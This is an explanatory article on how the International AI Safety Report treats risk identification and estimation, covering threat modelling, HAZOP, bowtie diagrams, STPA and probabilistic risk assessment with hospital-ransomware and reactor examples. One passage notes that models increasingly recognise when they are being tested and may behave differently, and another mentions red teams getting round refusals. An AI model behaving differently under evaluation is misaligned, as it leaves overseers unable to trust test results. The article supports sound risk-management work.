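# Risk identification, thresholds and risk tolerance in the International AI Safety Report

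## The reports and the risk management process they borrow

The *International AI Safety Report* is a series of scientific assessments of general-purpose AI, which includes models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts, such as the models behind chatbots. The series goes back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 30 nations agreed to build a shared body of evidence on the risks of the most advanced AI. According to the UK government's page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the United Kingdom, which hosted the summit, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to deliver the report. Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, has chaired every edition. The UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) runs the secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

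An interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), appeared in May 2024, in time for a second summit in Seoul. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January 2025, shortly before a third summit in Paris. Shorter "Key Updates" were then added between editions because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report, according to the press release *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (PR Newswire, 2025). The first update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), came out in October and covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) followed in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management. The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026)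 appeared in February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. It concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and, unlike the first, leaves out bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright.

### Who writes the reports

The number of contributing experts grew from 75 for the interim edition to 96 for the first full one and over 100 for the second. A smaller group of them, over 30 people in 2026, writes the text. Senior advisers then comment on the draft, as does an advisory panel nominated by some 30 governments and by international bodies such as the European Union and the United Nations. The writers have full discretion over the content, including which comments to take up. The United States had a nominee on the panel for the first two editions, but Bengio and colleagues do not list it among the nominating countries in 2026.

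Bengio excluded AI companies from work on the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, though he acknowledged that they do much of the research on assessing and reducing risk. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have been among the reviewers since the first full edition. In both the interim and first full editions, the contributors acknowledge that they disagree on questions "minor and major". The interim edition also includes an objection from the Irish panel member, Ciarán Seoighe, who thought its tone excessively negative.

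Neither full edition recommends specific policies. In the 2026 edition's chapter on risk management, Bengio and colleagues describe what developers, regulators and standards bodies do, and give evidence on how well it works where they have any, but do not advise anyone to do it. This limits what the reports can offer on acceptable risk. They can record that a nuclear regulator caps the estimated chance of an accident, but they cannot propose a cap for AI, because that would be a policy recommendation.

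### Hazard, risk and risk management

The risk management chapters use terms that predate AI. In the 2025 edition, Bengio defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, including social disruption and environmental damage as well as death and injury. Risk is defined as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. The interim edition defines risk in much the same way, but its glossary has no entry for hazard.

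For example, heating a pan of oil on a stove is a hazard in any kitchen because the oil can catch fire, but the risk varies a great deal. A cook who stands by the pan with a lid in reach faces a small chance of a fire, and probably a short one, while a cook who falls asleep faces a much larger chance of a much worse fire. Similarly, a chatbot's explanation of how to make a poison is a hazard, and the size of the risk depends on who asks, what they already know and what materials they can get. This is why Bengio notes that managing misuse depends on how skilled the people behind it are in practice.

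Measurement alone cannot settle the severity half of the definition, because people can agree on what an AI system did and still disagree about how bad it was. Bengio pointed out in the interim edition that whether an outcome is undesirable, and how much so, depends on human values in a given context. He also called "risk" and "safety" contentious terms, because one can always ask whose safety is at stake. Such disagreement is less of a problem for a reactor meltdown, which nobody wants, than for offensive text, because people disagree about what counts as offensive.

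The 2025 International AI Safety Report describes risk management as the systematic process of identifying, evaluating, mitigating and monitoring risks. The 2026 edition replaces "monitoring" with "governing", which fits the larger role it gives governance in the process.

### The stages of the process

The International AI Safety Report divides the process into five connected stages. In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to release a model that happens to be good at chemistry.

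1. **Risk identification** is finding, recognising and describing risks. The developer's staff sit down with outside chemists and write out how things could go wrong. One entry on their list is an amateur who uses the model to get past the steps in making a toxic agent where amateurs usually fail.
2. **Risk assessment** is working out the nature of a risk and its level. Testers measure how well the model answers the relevant chemistry questions. A red team, a group that plays the part of an attacker, tries to get round the model's refusals. The product of this stage is an estimate, which may be a number or only a phrase such as "somewhat more likely than before".
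3. **Risk evaluation** is comparing that estimate with criteria, to decide whether the risk is acceptable or tolerable. The developer has to hold "somewhat more likely" against some rule about how much more likely is too much.
4. **Risk mitigation** is choosing controls and putting them in place. The developer might filter dangerous questions, or open the model to a small group of vetted users first.
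5. **Risk governance** connects all of this to the way the organisation runs. It settles who may stop the release, who keeps the register of known risks, and what happens to an employee who thinks the estimate was too low and reports it.

The stages overlap and affect one another. Bengio wants identification and assessment to begin in the earliest design phase, before there is a finished model to test, and a filter added at the fourth stage changes the estimate made at the second. Bengio and colleagues therefore present the process as a cycle. The 2025 edition had five stages, but the cycle has four components: identification, then "analysis and evaluation", then mitigation, with governance in the centre because the other three depend on it. A test result, for example, has no effect unless someone is responsible for acting on it.

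The 2026 report merges assessment with evaluation, which reduces the parts of the process from five to four. This may be partly to tidy the terminology, since the leading standards divide the same process differently and use different names. Still, the older division has the advantage of separating two kinds of work. Assessment means estimating how large a risk is, which is a job for chemists, testers and statisticians. Evaluation means deciding whether that is too large, which testing cannot settle because it depends on risk tolerance, the level of risk that an organisation or a society is willing to accept. The 2026 definition still covers both, but the accompanying list of methods puts benchmarks and risk tolerance under one heading, as if they were tools of the same kind.

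Bengio also warns about the word "evaluation", which has two meanings here. In risk management it means the comparison with criteria just described. Among AI researchers it usually means a test of a model, such as a set of chemistry questions or a simulated office task. A model evaluation is therefore part of risk *assessment*, one stage before risk *evaluation*. A developer can run hundreds of model evaluations and publish every score without evaluating the risk, if nobody has written down which score would be too high.

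### How the editions changed

The interim edition is the most sceptical of the three. It found no well-established risk management or safety engineering practices for general-purpose AI like those in finance, insurance, health care and cybersecurity, only a few early attempts, including a framework from the US standards agency NIST. It describes techniques from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, but cautions that many existing approaches either do not apply directly to highly capable models or lack good studies of whether they work.

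Eight months later the same material had its own heading, "Lessons from other fields", and a more hopeful opening. Bengio wrote that risk management strategies from other domains can be applied to general-purpose AI, and that some guidance exists on how to adapt them, though doing so can be difficult. The passage lists planned audits, standardised documentation, redundant defences, safety buffers and the rule that risk be kept as low as reasonably practicable, and it covers engineering methods at more length. The edition also has a table of 26 practices, sorted by stage, that shows where each is used. Many of these uses are outside AI. For example, oil companies use one method to visualise how major accidents unfold, and banks use another to judge credit risk.

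The 2026 edition replaces the passage on lessons from other fields with four catalogues, one for each component, containing 37 methods in all. The column on domains of use is now a column of examples from AI. For risk matrices (grids that rank risks by likelihood and impact), the 2025 edition referred to banks and supply chains, while the 2026 edition refers to AI developers' own safety documents. The 2026 edition also moves safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context, from mitigation to analysis and evaluation. That category suits them better because an argument that a system is safe does not make it safer, though preparing the argument may.

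| | Interim edition (May 2024) | First full edition (January 2025) | Second full edition (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the process | Identification, assessment and prioritisation, then control of the main risks | Five stages | Four components, with governance at the centre |
| Definition of hazard | None in the glossary | Yes | Yes, with fewer examples of harm |
| Other industries | Techniques discussed; no well-established practices found for general-purpose AI | Passage on lessons from other fields, plus one table of practices | Four catalogues of methods, with examples from AI |
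| Place of safety cases | Discussed among the risk management techniques | Mitigation | Analysis and evaluation |

AI developers use more of these methods than they did in 2024, and the longer catalogues in later editions reflect that. This growth doesn't show that AI established its safety engineering practices within two years, or that the methods reduce harm. In January 2025 Bengio described most of the efforts as not yet validated, standardised or widely used, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still found only limited evidence of how well the methods work in the real world. Their catalogues also include the caveat that not every method will suit every developer.

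### Why the borrowing is hard

All three editions give two reasons why practices from other industries do not transfer easily. (Each adds something further, such as how poorly anyone understands the inside of these models, or how complex their interactions with people and institutions are.)

One difficulty is that general-purpose AI has open-ended uses. Bengio contrasts it with a spam filter. A spam filter has one job and fails mainly by throwing out legitimate mail, so an engineer can measure how often that happens with fair confidence. A general-purpose model has no fixed set of jobs. People use it in hospitals, where an error may injure someone, and to write fiction, where the same error may not matter, and the developer often learns of a use only after it has begun. Users can type anything, in any of thousands of languages. Bengio concludes that nobody can test such a system in every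 relevant context. This is a problem for the borrowed process from the first stage on, because identifying risks requires knowing roughly what the system will be doing.

The other is rapid change. An assessment describes a system on the day of the test, but a general-purpose model's capabilities can rise afterwards without anyone building a new model. Bengio points out that a small amount of well-chosen extra training data can sharply improve a model's performance in a particular field, at little cost. New models also arrive quickly. On SWE-bench, which tests whether AI systems can repair faults in real software, the best score was 2% in October 2023, 26% around the time of the interim edition and 42% when the first full edition was finished.

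Work on the January 2025 edition of the report finished on 5 December 2024. Before the edition came out, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model that were well above those of any earlier model in programming, abstract reasoning and science. Bengio added a note at the front asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written.

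## How hazards are identified

The later stages of risk management can only deal with risks that have been identified, so a risk missed at this stage is likely to be missed in all of them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes what international standards ask for in risk identification. Analysts start by describing the system's purpose, foreseeable misuse, boundaries, users and the other people it will affect. They then gather expert opinion, records of past incidents and existing lists of risks. From these they produce a list that gives each risk's source, the event that source could lead to, the causes, the consequences (including who would suffer them) and any existing controls. They record the list in a risk register, with its assumptions and a history of changes, so that an outsider can check how an entry got there.

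A source of risk need not be dangerous in itself. Ziosi and colleagues include unclear authority over who may switch a system off, alongside direct dangers such as high voltage.

### Why specific entries matter

The 2025 International AI Safety Report argues that better-specified risks are easier to assess and mitigate, and uses false information as an example. General-purpose models sometimes make things up, so "false information" is an accurate name for the risk, but it is too broad to help a tester much. A narrower version is that a voter asks a chatbot where to cast a ballot and the model invents a polling station. A tester can ask for the polling stations in a few hundred districts, compare the answers with the official list and count the errors. The harm is also clearer, since a voter who goes to the wrong place may miss the election. The remedy is clearer too, and might be to send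 such questions to the electoral authority's website.

To list wrong answers about voting as a hazard, a team has to know that people ask chatbots about voting, which is why Bengio ties specificity to knowledge of how people use a system. Narrow entries also leave gaps. For example, a team that checks a chatbot's answers about polling stations may never check its answers about registration deadlines.

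Deliberate misuse needs the same narrowing, from a category such as "cyberattacks" to a usable entry. One entry might be that a person with no technical training uses a general-purpose model to attack a hospital with ransomware, which is software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. The attack would mainly affect patients, whose treatment may be delayed and whose records may leak. This hypothetical case is good for comparing methods because the victims have no dealings with the company that built the model.

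### Which methods the reports name

| Method | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Risk taxonomies | Identification | Identification |
| Threat modelling | Identification | Identification, with AI developers as examples |
| HAZOP (hazard and operability study) | In the text on identification, but not in the table of practices | Not in the four catalogues |
| Bowtie diagram | Evaluation | Analysis and evaluation |
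| STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis) | Only a broader entry, "safety analysis", under assessment | Analysis and evaluation, as a form of system safety analysis |

The interim edition's section on risk management describes safety analysis in general terms but names none of the five. The reports place the bowtie and STPA outside identification, but both methods can also reveal hazards that nobody had listed. Ziosi and colleagues note that many of these techniques serve several stages at once.

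### Taxonomies and threat modelling

A risk taxonomy is a list of risks grouped by category. A team goes through a published taxonomy category by category, asks how each kind of risk could arise in its own product, and writes down the specific cases. Bengio (2025) mentions categories including the memorisation of training data, which can breach copyright or privacy, and malicious uses such as writing malware. The method is good at catching whole categories that a team would otherwise forget, such as copyright, which security engineers might overlook.

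Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, recommend taxonomies for this reason, but warn that they take a long time to develop and can give a false sense of completeness. Databases of past incidents, such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, can fill some gaps with real cases, but they cannot include accidents that have not happened yet. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many of these databases rely on voluntary reports, which are biased towards events that attracted public attention rather than those that are most likely or most severe.

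A taxonomy might lead a team to write "malware" on its list. Threat modelling, which comes from computer security, turns that word into a story with an attacker in it. For the hospital case, the team would ask:

1. What is worth attacking, and why? (The hospital cannot treat patients normally without its records, so it may pay quickly.)
2. Who would attack it, and what do they already have? (Someone who wants money and has a computer, but no training.)
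3. Where would that person get stuck without help?
4. Could the model get them past that point?

The last two questions make the method useful for general-purpose AI because they separate what the model adds from what the attacker could do without it. Answering them also requires facts that a developer may not have, such as what resources attackers have.

AI companies have adopted threat modelling more than any other method here, except perhaps taxonomies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the threats that major developers commonly model: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. But because threat modelling is built around attackers, it tends to overlook harm that nobody intends, as with the invented polling station.

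### HAZOP

HAZOP began in the chemical industry. It rests on the theory that accidents start when something departs from what the designers or operators intended, as *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) explains. A team of experts from several disciplines takes one part of the system at a time, states what that part is supposed to do, and applies a fixed set of guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "early" and "late". In a chemical plant, the intention might be that coolant flows through a pipe at a certain rate. The team would then consider "no flow" and ask what could stop the coolant and what would happen next.

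In the hospital case, one part might be the filter that screens requests to the model. It is meant to block requests for help with an attack and let legitimate security questions through.

- No: the filter stops running after a software update, and nobody notices.
- Less: it works well in English and poorly in other languages.
- More: it also blocks the hospital's own security staff while they are trying to repair their systems.
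- Late: it flags a conversation after the user already has the answer.

Threat modelling would probably miss the failed update and the blocked security staff, because neither involves a clever attack. The guide words make the team consider both.

HAZOP looks for departures from a system's intended function, so that function must be clear, as it is for a pipe. A model that answers almost any question has no intended function stated in a form that a team could work through word by word. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) reports that the method has succeeded on relatively simple systems but that systems which learn are too complex to analyse with it directly. It proposes dividing the system into levels and running a HAZOP on each, though the usual guide words remain unproven for machine learning. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring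 Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, rejected HAZOP for their study partly because it does not assume an adversary. That objection may be too strict for a filter, which has a fairly clear job, but it is fair for a whole general-purpose model.

### The bowtie diagram

A bowtie diagram puts one unwanted event in the middle, with lines connecting it to its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes it as a combination of two older diagrams: a fault tree, which works backwards from an event to its causes, and an event tree, which works forwards to its consequences. The analyst then marks the controls on each line, where those on the left should prevent the event and those on the right should limit the damage if it happens.

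For the hospital, the central event is that ransomware locks the computer systems and staff can no longer open patient records.

Three causes lead to it from the left. First, an untrained person gets help from the model that they could not easily have found elsewhere. The developer is responsible for the preventive controls here, which are training the model to refuse, vetting users, and monitoring accounts for signs of misuse. Second, the hospital runs out-of-date software, and the control is to update it promptly. Third, an employee gives away a password, and a second login step can make that password less useful to a thief.

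The consequences on the right of the diagram include cancelled operations, emergency patients who wait too long, leaked medical records and the cost of rebuilding the systems. Backups kept off the hospital's network shorten the outage, paper procedures let wards keep working during it, and an agreement with neighbouring hospitals gives ambulances somewhere else to go. None of these recovery controls protects records that the attacker has already copied, so the line to "leaked medical records" has no controls on it. The diagram is most useful for showing gaps like this.

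It also shows who holds the controls. The developer's controls are all on a single line on the left, and the hospital has to provide nearly all the others. A developer that looked only at its own model would not see this.

Bowties are quick to learn. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), developers of AI agents each filled one in during an interview, starting from a risk they had tried to mitigate. Koessler and Schuett count this simplicity as a strength, but say the method tends to oversimplify and often records what people already know instead of producing new knowledge. A detailed bowtie could also help an attacker, so some need careful protection.

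Carlucci and colleagues' more basic objection is that bowties assume a clearly identifiable triggering event. The hospital has one, because its systems are working in the morning and locked in the afternoon. A company that slowly comes to rely on AI-written code its staff no longer check properly may never have such an event. Bowties and fault trees also trace accidents to failures of individual parts, but some accidents happen while every part is working.

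### Systems-theoretic process analysis

STPA addresses that last kind of accident. It grew out of work by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who in the early 2000s proposed treating safety as a problem of control. In her view, people, organisations and machines constrain one another, and accidents happen when the constraints are inadequate. STPA's four steps would go roughly as follows for the hospital.

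1. **Define the losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome that the people concerned find unacceptable, such as a patient coming to harm because records are unavailable. "Hazard" has a narrower meaning here than in the International AI Safety Report. It is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough, for example that someone planning an attack still has access to the model.
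2. **Draw the control structure.** The diagram shows who can give instructions to whom, and what information comes back. The developer's misuse team can suspend accounts, for instance, and monitoring software tells the team about suspicious ones.
3. **Look for unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each instruction and asks how it could cause a hazard if it were missing, if someone gave it when they should not, if it came at the wrong time, or if it lasted too long or not long enough. The misuse team might fail to suspend the attacker, suspend the hospital's security staff by mistake, act only after the attack, or lift a suspension too soon.
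4. **Work out why that would happen.** Suppose the hospital traces the attack to a particular user and tells the police, but nobody has a way to tell the developer. The account stays open, and the same person moves on to another hospital.

In that last scenario, the monitoring software, the police and the hospital all work as intended, and the fault is a missing line of communication. A HAZOP of the filter would not find this fault, and a bowtie diagram would show it only if someone had already thought of it.

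The 2025 International AI Safety Report describes safety analysis as anticipating how component failures lead to hazards. The 2026 edition's entry adds interactions between subsystems, human factors and environmental conditions, and names System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

#### Studies of STPA on AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three systems: a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an insulin pump controlled by a learning algorithm, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They met the insulin researchers monthly for eight months, and for the image generators they held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The STPA steps carried over with adjustments. For example, if a hospital requires its doctors to follow the sepsis warnings, the model in practice controls the doctors, whatever its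 official role. The researchers also found a scenario that traditional STPA does not usually consider, in which an update or retraining changes what a system can do before its safeguards are adjusted to match. They checked their results against published work and expert opinion. These checks make the hazards credible but do not show that a simpler method would have missed them.

Carlucci and colleagues used public documents to reconstruct a generic AI company that uses AI agents to write its own code, then applied STPA and two related methods to it. With one of these methods, which checks a planned system for gaps in control, they found about 50 points where the public record was incomplete or inconsistent. For example, the documents name someone who can expand a deployment before an audit but no one who can cut one back, a gap that no test of a model's abilities would reveal. They caution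 that the gaps are in what companies publish and may not exist inside the companies. They also expect that other analysts would draw different diagrams and find different hazards.

The best evidence that hazard analysis is worth the effort comes from outside AI safety. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot at Google on the reliability of its services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and Google judged that finding them in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The incidents were real, but the claim that they would have been prevented is Google's own judgement.

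Mylius suggests that AI models could reduce the cost by doing part of the work. The AI tools would then need analysis themselves. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of an AI-assisted hazard analysis tool, which found that a tampered system description could steer the results and that the tool might email a report with unresolved errors. It is also still partly unclear whether STPA suits AI at all. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that developers specify AI systems largely through examples, whereas the systems STPA was developed for follow written procedures.

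### Before or after the model exists

In the 2025 edition, Bengio criticised AI developers for mostly assessing risk after they have built a model, by running tests on it and translating the scores into estimates of risk. Traditional safety engineers analyse the causes and consequences of possible accidents before they finish a design. Bengio warned that relying on the developers' retrospective approach can lead to major omissions and misjudgements.

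*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), a paper on industrial safety, makes the usual argument that early analysis avoids expensive retrofitting. Starting early also leaves more options open. If a developer considers the hospital case before training, it can leave certain material out of the training data or plan to release the model only to vetted users. Once the model is finished, the developer has to rely more on filters and monitoring.

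Developers can reasonably reply that nobody can work out a general-purpose model's abilities from its design, whereas an engineer can tell from the drawings roughly what a bridge will carry. Developers choose the data and the training method, then have to test the model to find out what it learned. Testing is therefore necessary, but Bengio's criticism is about what is missing before it, because tests only check for what somebody has thought to look for.

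Bengio and colleagues report in the 2026 edition that many developers now highlight their use of threat modelling. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to do threat modelling in advance if it expects a model to go significantly beyond the current frontier. The promise does not cover more ordinary releases, and the reviewers wanted developers to publish more about how they expect harm to come about.

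Mylius found that developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. In February 2026, Ziosi and colleagues found that many frameworks still focused more on what models can do and how they tend to behave than on who gets access and how customers build models into other products. Companies may do more in private than they publish. Public evidence suggests they now think ahead about a handful of catastrophic scenarios, but there is little sign that they examine a whole system methodically before building it.

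### Who takes part

All of these methods depend on the people using them. In the interim edition, Bengio wrote that who takes part and how they organise the discussion strongly influence which flaws are examined, so it is easy to miss an area of concern or define it badly. For example, a security engineer can explain how ransomware gets into a hospital, but a nurse is more likely to know which system the ward cannot do without for an hour.

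STPA starts from the losses that stakeholders find unacceptable, so the choice of stakeholders matters. In their study of AI companies, Carlucci and colleagues defined losses from the developer's point of view, including stolen intellectual property and loss of control over the company's own code. They acknowledge that this appears to understate the stakes. Mylius's demonstration of the method, on an AI agent that might leak its developer's code, also listed only the company's losses, though he notes that a full analysis could include other people's. Neither list would include harm to a patient whose operation was cancelled.

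In 2025, Bengio recommended broad participation in identifying hazards, by involving affected communities, giving the public simple ways to report harm, and running crowd audits, in which ordinary users look for problems together. The case for leaving hazard identification to experts is that the methods are technical and some of the results, such as a detailed bowtie analysis of an attack, are unsafe to share. The 2025 table's entry for "engagement with relevant experts and communities" became "expert consultation" in 2026, though the description still mentions users and affected communities.

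de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tested a middle course in a Dutch city. The city uses a program that applies written legal rules to help caseworkers decide who can receive welfare benefits, and it describes the program in a public register of algorithms. The researchers involved eight people from the city's staff, the municipal ombudsman's office (which mediates complaints) and civil society organisations. Six of them annotated a map of the system, and the researchers used the results for an STPA. They identified hazards that they could not have seen from the register alone. Staff might handle complaints one at a time, for instance, so that nobody notices a pattern of errors and the developers never correct it. The program is much simpler than a general-purpose model, and the study is small, but it does show outsiders adding to the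 list.

It also shows how unequal the participants were. The register recorded only that the city had carried out impact assessments. The researchers saw one of them because city staff cooperated, but it gave no error rate, on the grounds that errors were too marginal to quantify. Civil society groups had no formal authority to demand the same access. The ombudsman's staff contributed least to the map, partly because they think about individual people and the exercise required them to think about systems. Benefit claimants did not take part. The researchers chose organisations that act for them, reasoning that people often need legal or technical expertise to make their case even when they know they have been harmed.

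Bengio acknowledged in 2025 that power dynamics make participation difficult, and Ziosi and colleagues list turning participation into concrete action as an open problem. A nurse invited to a workshop can propose a hazard for the register, but the developer still decides whether it stays there and whether anyone tests for it.

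## How the size of a risk is estimated

Once a risk is on the register, the next step is to estimate its size. AI developers mostly describe the size in words, for example by saying that a model could give "meaningful uplift" to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. Nuclear engineers use a numerical method called probabilistic risk assessment, which several research groups have tried to apply to AI.

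### Probabilistic risk assessment in nuclear power

Serious reactor accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate their probability by counting past accidents. Engineers instead combine the probabilities of smaller failures, such as a pump that does not start, which happen often enough to measure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of this approach to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

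An assessment starts from an initiating event, something that disturbs normal operation. Engineers then use an event tree and a fault tree, the two diagrams that a bowtie combines. The event tree splits at each safety system, according to whether the system works or fails. Each failure has a fault tree, which joins the causes of the failure with AND where all of them must occur and with OR where one is enough.

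A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it loses its outside electricity supply once in ten years on average, or 0.1 times a year. Two diesel generators should then start. Each fails to start 2% of the time, so if the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. But the generators share a fuel tank, and there is a 0.0006 chance that bad fuel stops them both. The fault tree for "no emergency power" is "generator A fails AND generator B fails, OR the fuel is bad", which has a total probability of about 0.001.

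If the generators fail, a steam-driven pump can still cool the reactor core for a while, but it fails 10% of the time. The operators then have to restore power quickly, and half the time they are too late. The event tree has four endings:

| After the loss of outside power | Calculation | Times per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generators start | 0.1 × 0.999 | 0.0999 | Safe |
| The generators fail, the pump works | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.9 | 0.00009 | Safe |
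| Both fail, operators restore power in time | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.000005 | Safe |
| Both fail, operators are too late | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.000005 | Core damage |

This chain of events would damage the core about once in 200,000 years of operation. A full assessment repeats this calculation for other initiating events, such as a burst pipe, and adds up the results.

Engineers do not know any of these inputs exactly, so they give each one a range. In a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. Analysts often summarise the resulting spread of estimates by its 5th and 95th percentiles. In the example, varying only the chance of bad fuel from 0.0001 to 0.003 moves the estimate from once in 400,000 years to about once in 60,000.

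The tree also shows where to spend money. Adding a third generator on the same tank would cut this risk by about 40%, while giving each of the two existing generators its own tank would cut it by nearly 60%. Some regulators also compare the final figure with a numerical limit.

### Why AI is harder to quantify

Probabilistic risk assessment requires engineers to list in advance the ways a system can fail. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but cannot divide a neural network in this way. A model's decision rules are also hard to inspect, and further training can change them. The researchers compare assessing a model to assessing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

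In the interim edition, Bengio called quantitative methods for general-purpose AI "very nascent". He wrote that it was unclear how to obtain quantitative safety guarantees, and that many concerns, such as bias and misinformation, might not be quantifiable. The first full edition found no fully validated, systematic way to assess how likely and how severe the harms are, but said that existing methods could improve greatly. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues gave probabilistic risk assessment its own entry in their catalogue, noting that researchers had adapted it for advanced AI. The entry is two sentences long and gives no evidence of how well the adaptation works.

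The many numbers developers get from testing their models are not estimates of risk. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that measures what a model can do. A red team can show that a model is able to produce a dangerous answer, but not how often people will ask for one or what they will do with it. Bengio concluded in 2025 that such tests cannot give a reliable estimate of risk without strong assumptions about how people will use the model. By 2026, models were also increasingly able to recognise when they were being tested, and might behave differently as a result.

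Researchers can get numbers even for harms like bias by asking experts to estimate them. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the possible severity of harm over five years from each of a wide range of AI risks, including discrimination and misinformation. The researchers described each level of severity in words, and the descriptions covered damage to rights, democracy and wellbeing as well as injuries and financial losses. This gives everyone the same scale, but it measures expert opinion and cannot settle disagreements about what counts as discrimination.

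### Bands and risk matrices

Wisakanto and colleagues deal with the lack of failure data by asking for bands instead of exact probabilities. A band might cover a factor of ten, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year". An assessment under their framework goes roughly as follows.

1. The assessors look for hazards under four headings: what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society it could affect. They consider the harm it could do by being bad at something as well as by being good at it. For instance, a model that is good at chemistry might help a poisoner, and one that is bad at it might tell a user to mix the wrong cleaning products.
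2. They trace how each hazard could lead to harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.
3. They choose a likelihood band and a severity band for each path, with the help of reference examples, and write down their evidence and assumptions.
4. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

Jackson and colleagues call this method robust and defensible, although Wisakanto is one of those colleagues. Using bands is an honest response to missing data, but choosing a band is still a matter of judgement. Two assessors with the same evidence could easily choose neighbouring bands, which would put their estimates up to a hundred times apart.

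Risk matrices use bands more simply, in a grid of likelihood and impact. A matrix is quick to fill in and easy for a board of directors to read, but it can hide very large differences. Suppose one cell covers probabilities from 1% to 10% a year and losses from £1 million to £100 million. A 1% chance of losing £1 million (an average loss of £10,000 a year) then falls in the same cell as a 10% chance of losing £100 million (an average loss of £10 million a year). A matrix also usually shows each risk as a single point, so a reader cannot tell whether the assessor had good data or was guessing.

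### The hospital case in numbers

A basic estimate for the hospital ransomware case needs only three inputs. Suppose, using invented figures, that untrained attackers make 2,000 attempts a year on a country's hospitals, that the model's help raises their success rate from 1% to 2%, and that each successful attack does £5 million of harm. Without the model, 20 attacks succeed each year, and with it, 40 do. The model therefore adds £100 million of harm a year (20 × £5 million) to the £100 million that would happen anyway. This added harm is the model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

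Each input is hard to estimate in practice. Hospitals may not notice failed attacks, and some victims do not report successful ones. Researchers could measure the rise in the success rate with an uplift study, which compares people who have access to a model with people who do not, but the results for volunteers attacking a test network may differ from those for criminals attacking a real hospital. The £5 million figure must either include a monetary value for delayed treatment or leave out the harm to patients.

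Ranges are therefore more realistic. If there are only 500 attempts and the success rate rises by 0.25 percentage points, the added harm is £6.25 million a year. If there are 8,000 attempts and the rate rises by 4 points, the added harm is £1.6 billion. Each input is uncertain by only a factor of four in either direction, but the top of the resulting range is 256 times the bottom.

Those extremes exaggerate the uncertainty if the two inputs are unrelated, because both inputs would have to take unlikely values at once. If each range covers 90% of the plausible values, and the values follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), a simulation would put 90% of its results between about £14 million and £710 million. The average result would be about £200 million, twice the central estimate, because a few very bad outcomes pull it up.

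But the inputs are probably related, because an AI model that makes attacks more likely to succeed would also attract more attackers. If the two inputs rose and fell exactly together, the 90% range would again be £6.25 million to £1.6 billion. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models of AI risk treat their inputs as independent, and that this is rarely justified. Accounting for the relationships is laborious, since a risk model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten inputs has 45.

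### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did a more elaborate version of this calculation with real data. They built nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each one multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. One concerns ransomware gangs of about ten people that attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They first estimated the harm without AI:

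| Factor | Central estimate | 5th to 95th percentile | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 | About 700 users of ransomware services, narrowed down by size, target and method |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | The time an attack takes, and the number of past successes |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | Given for individual steps, such as 60% to 90% for encrypting the files | The chances of success at each step, multiplied together |
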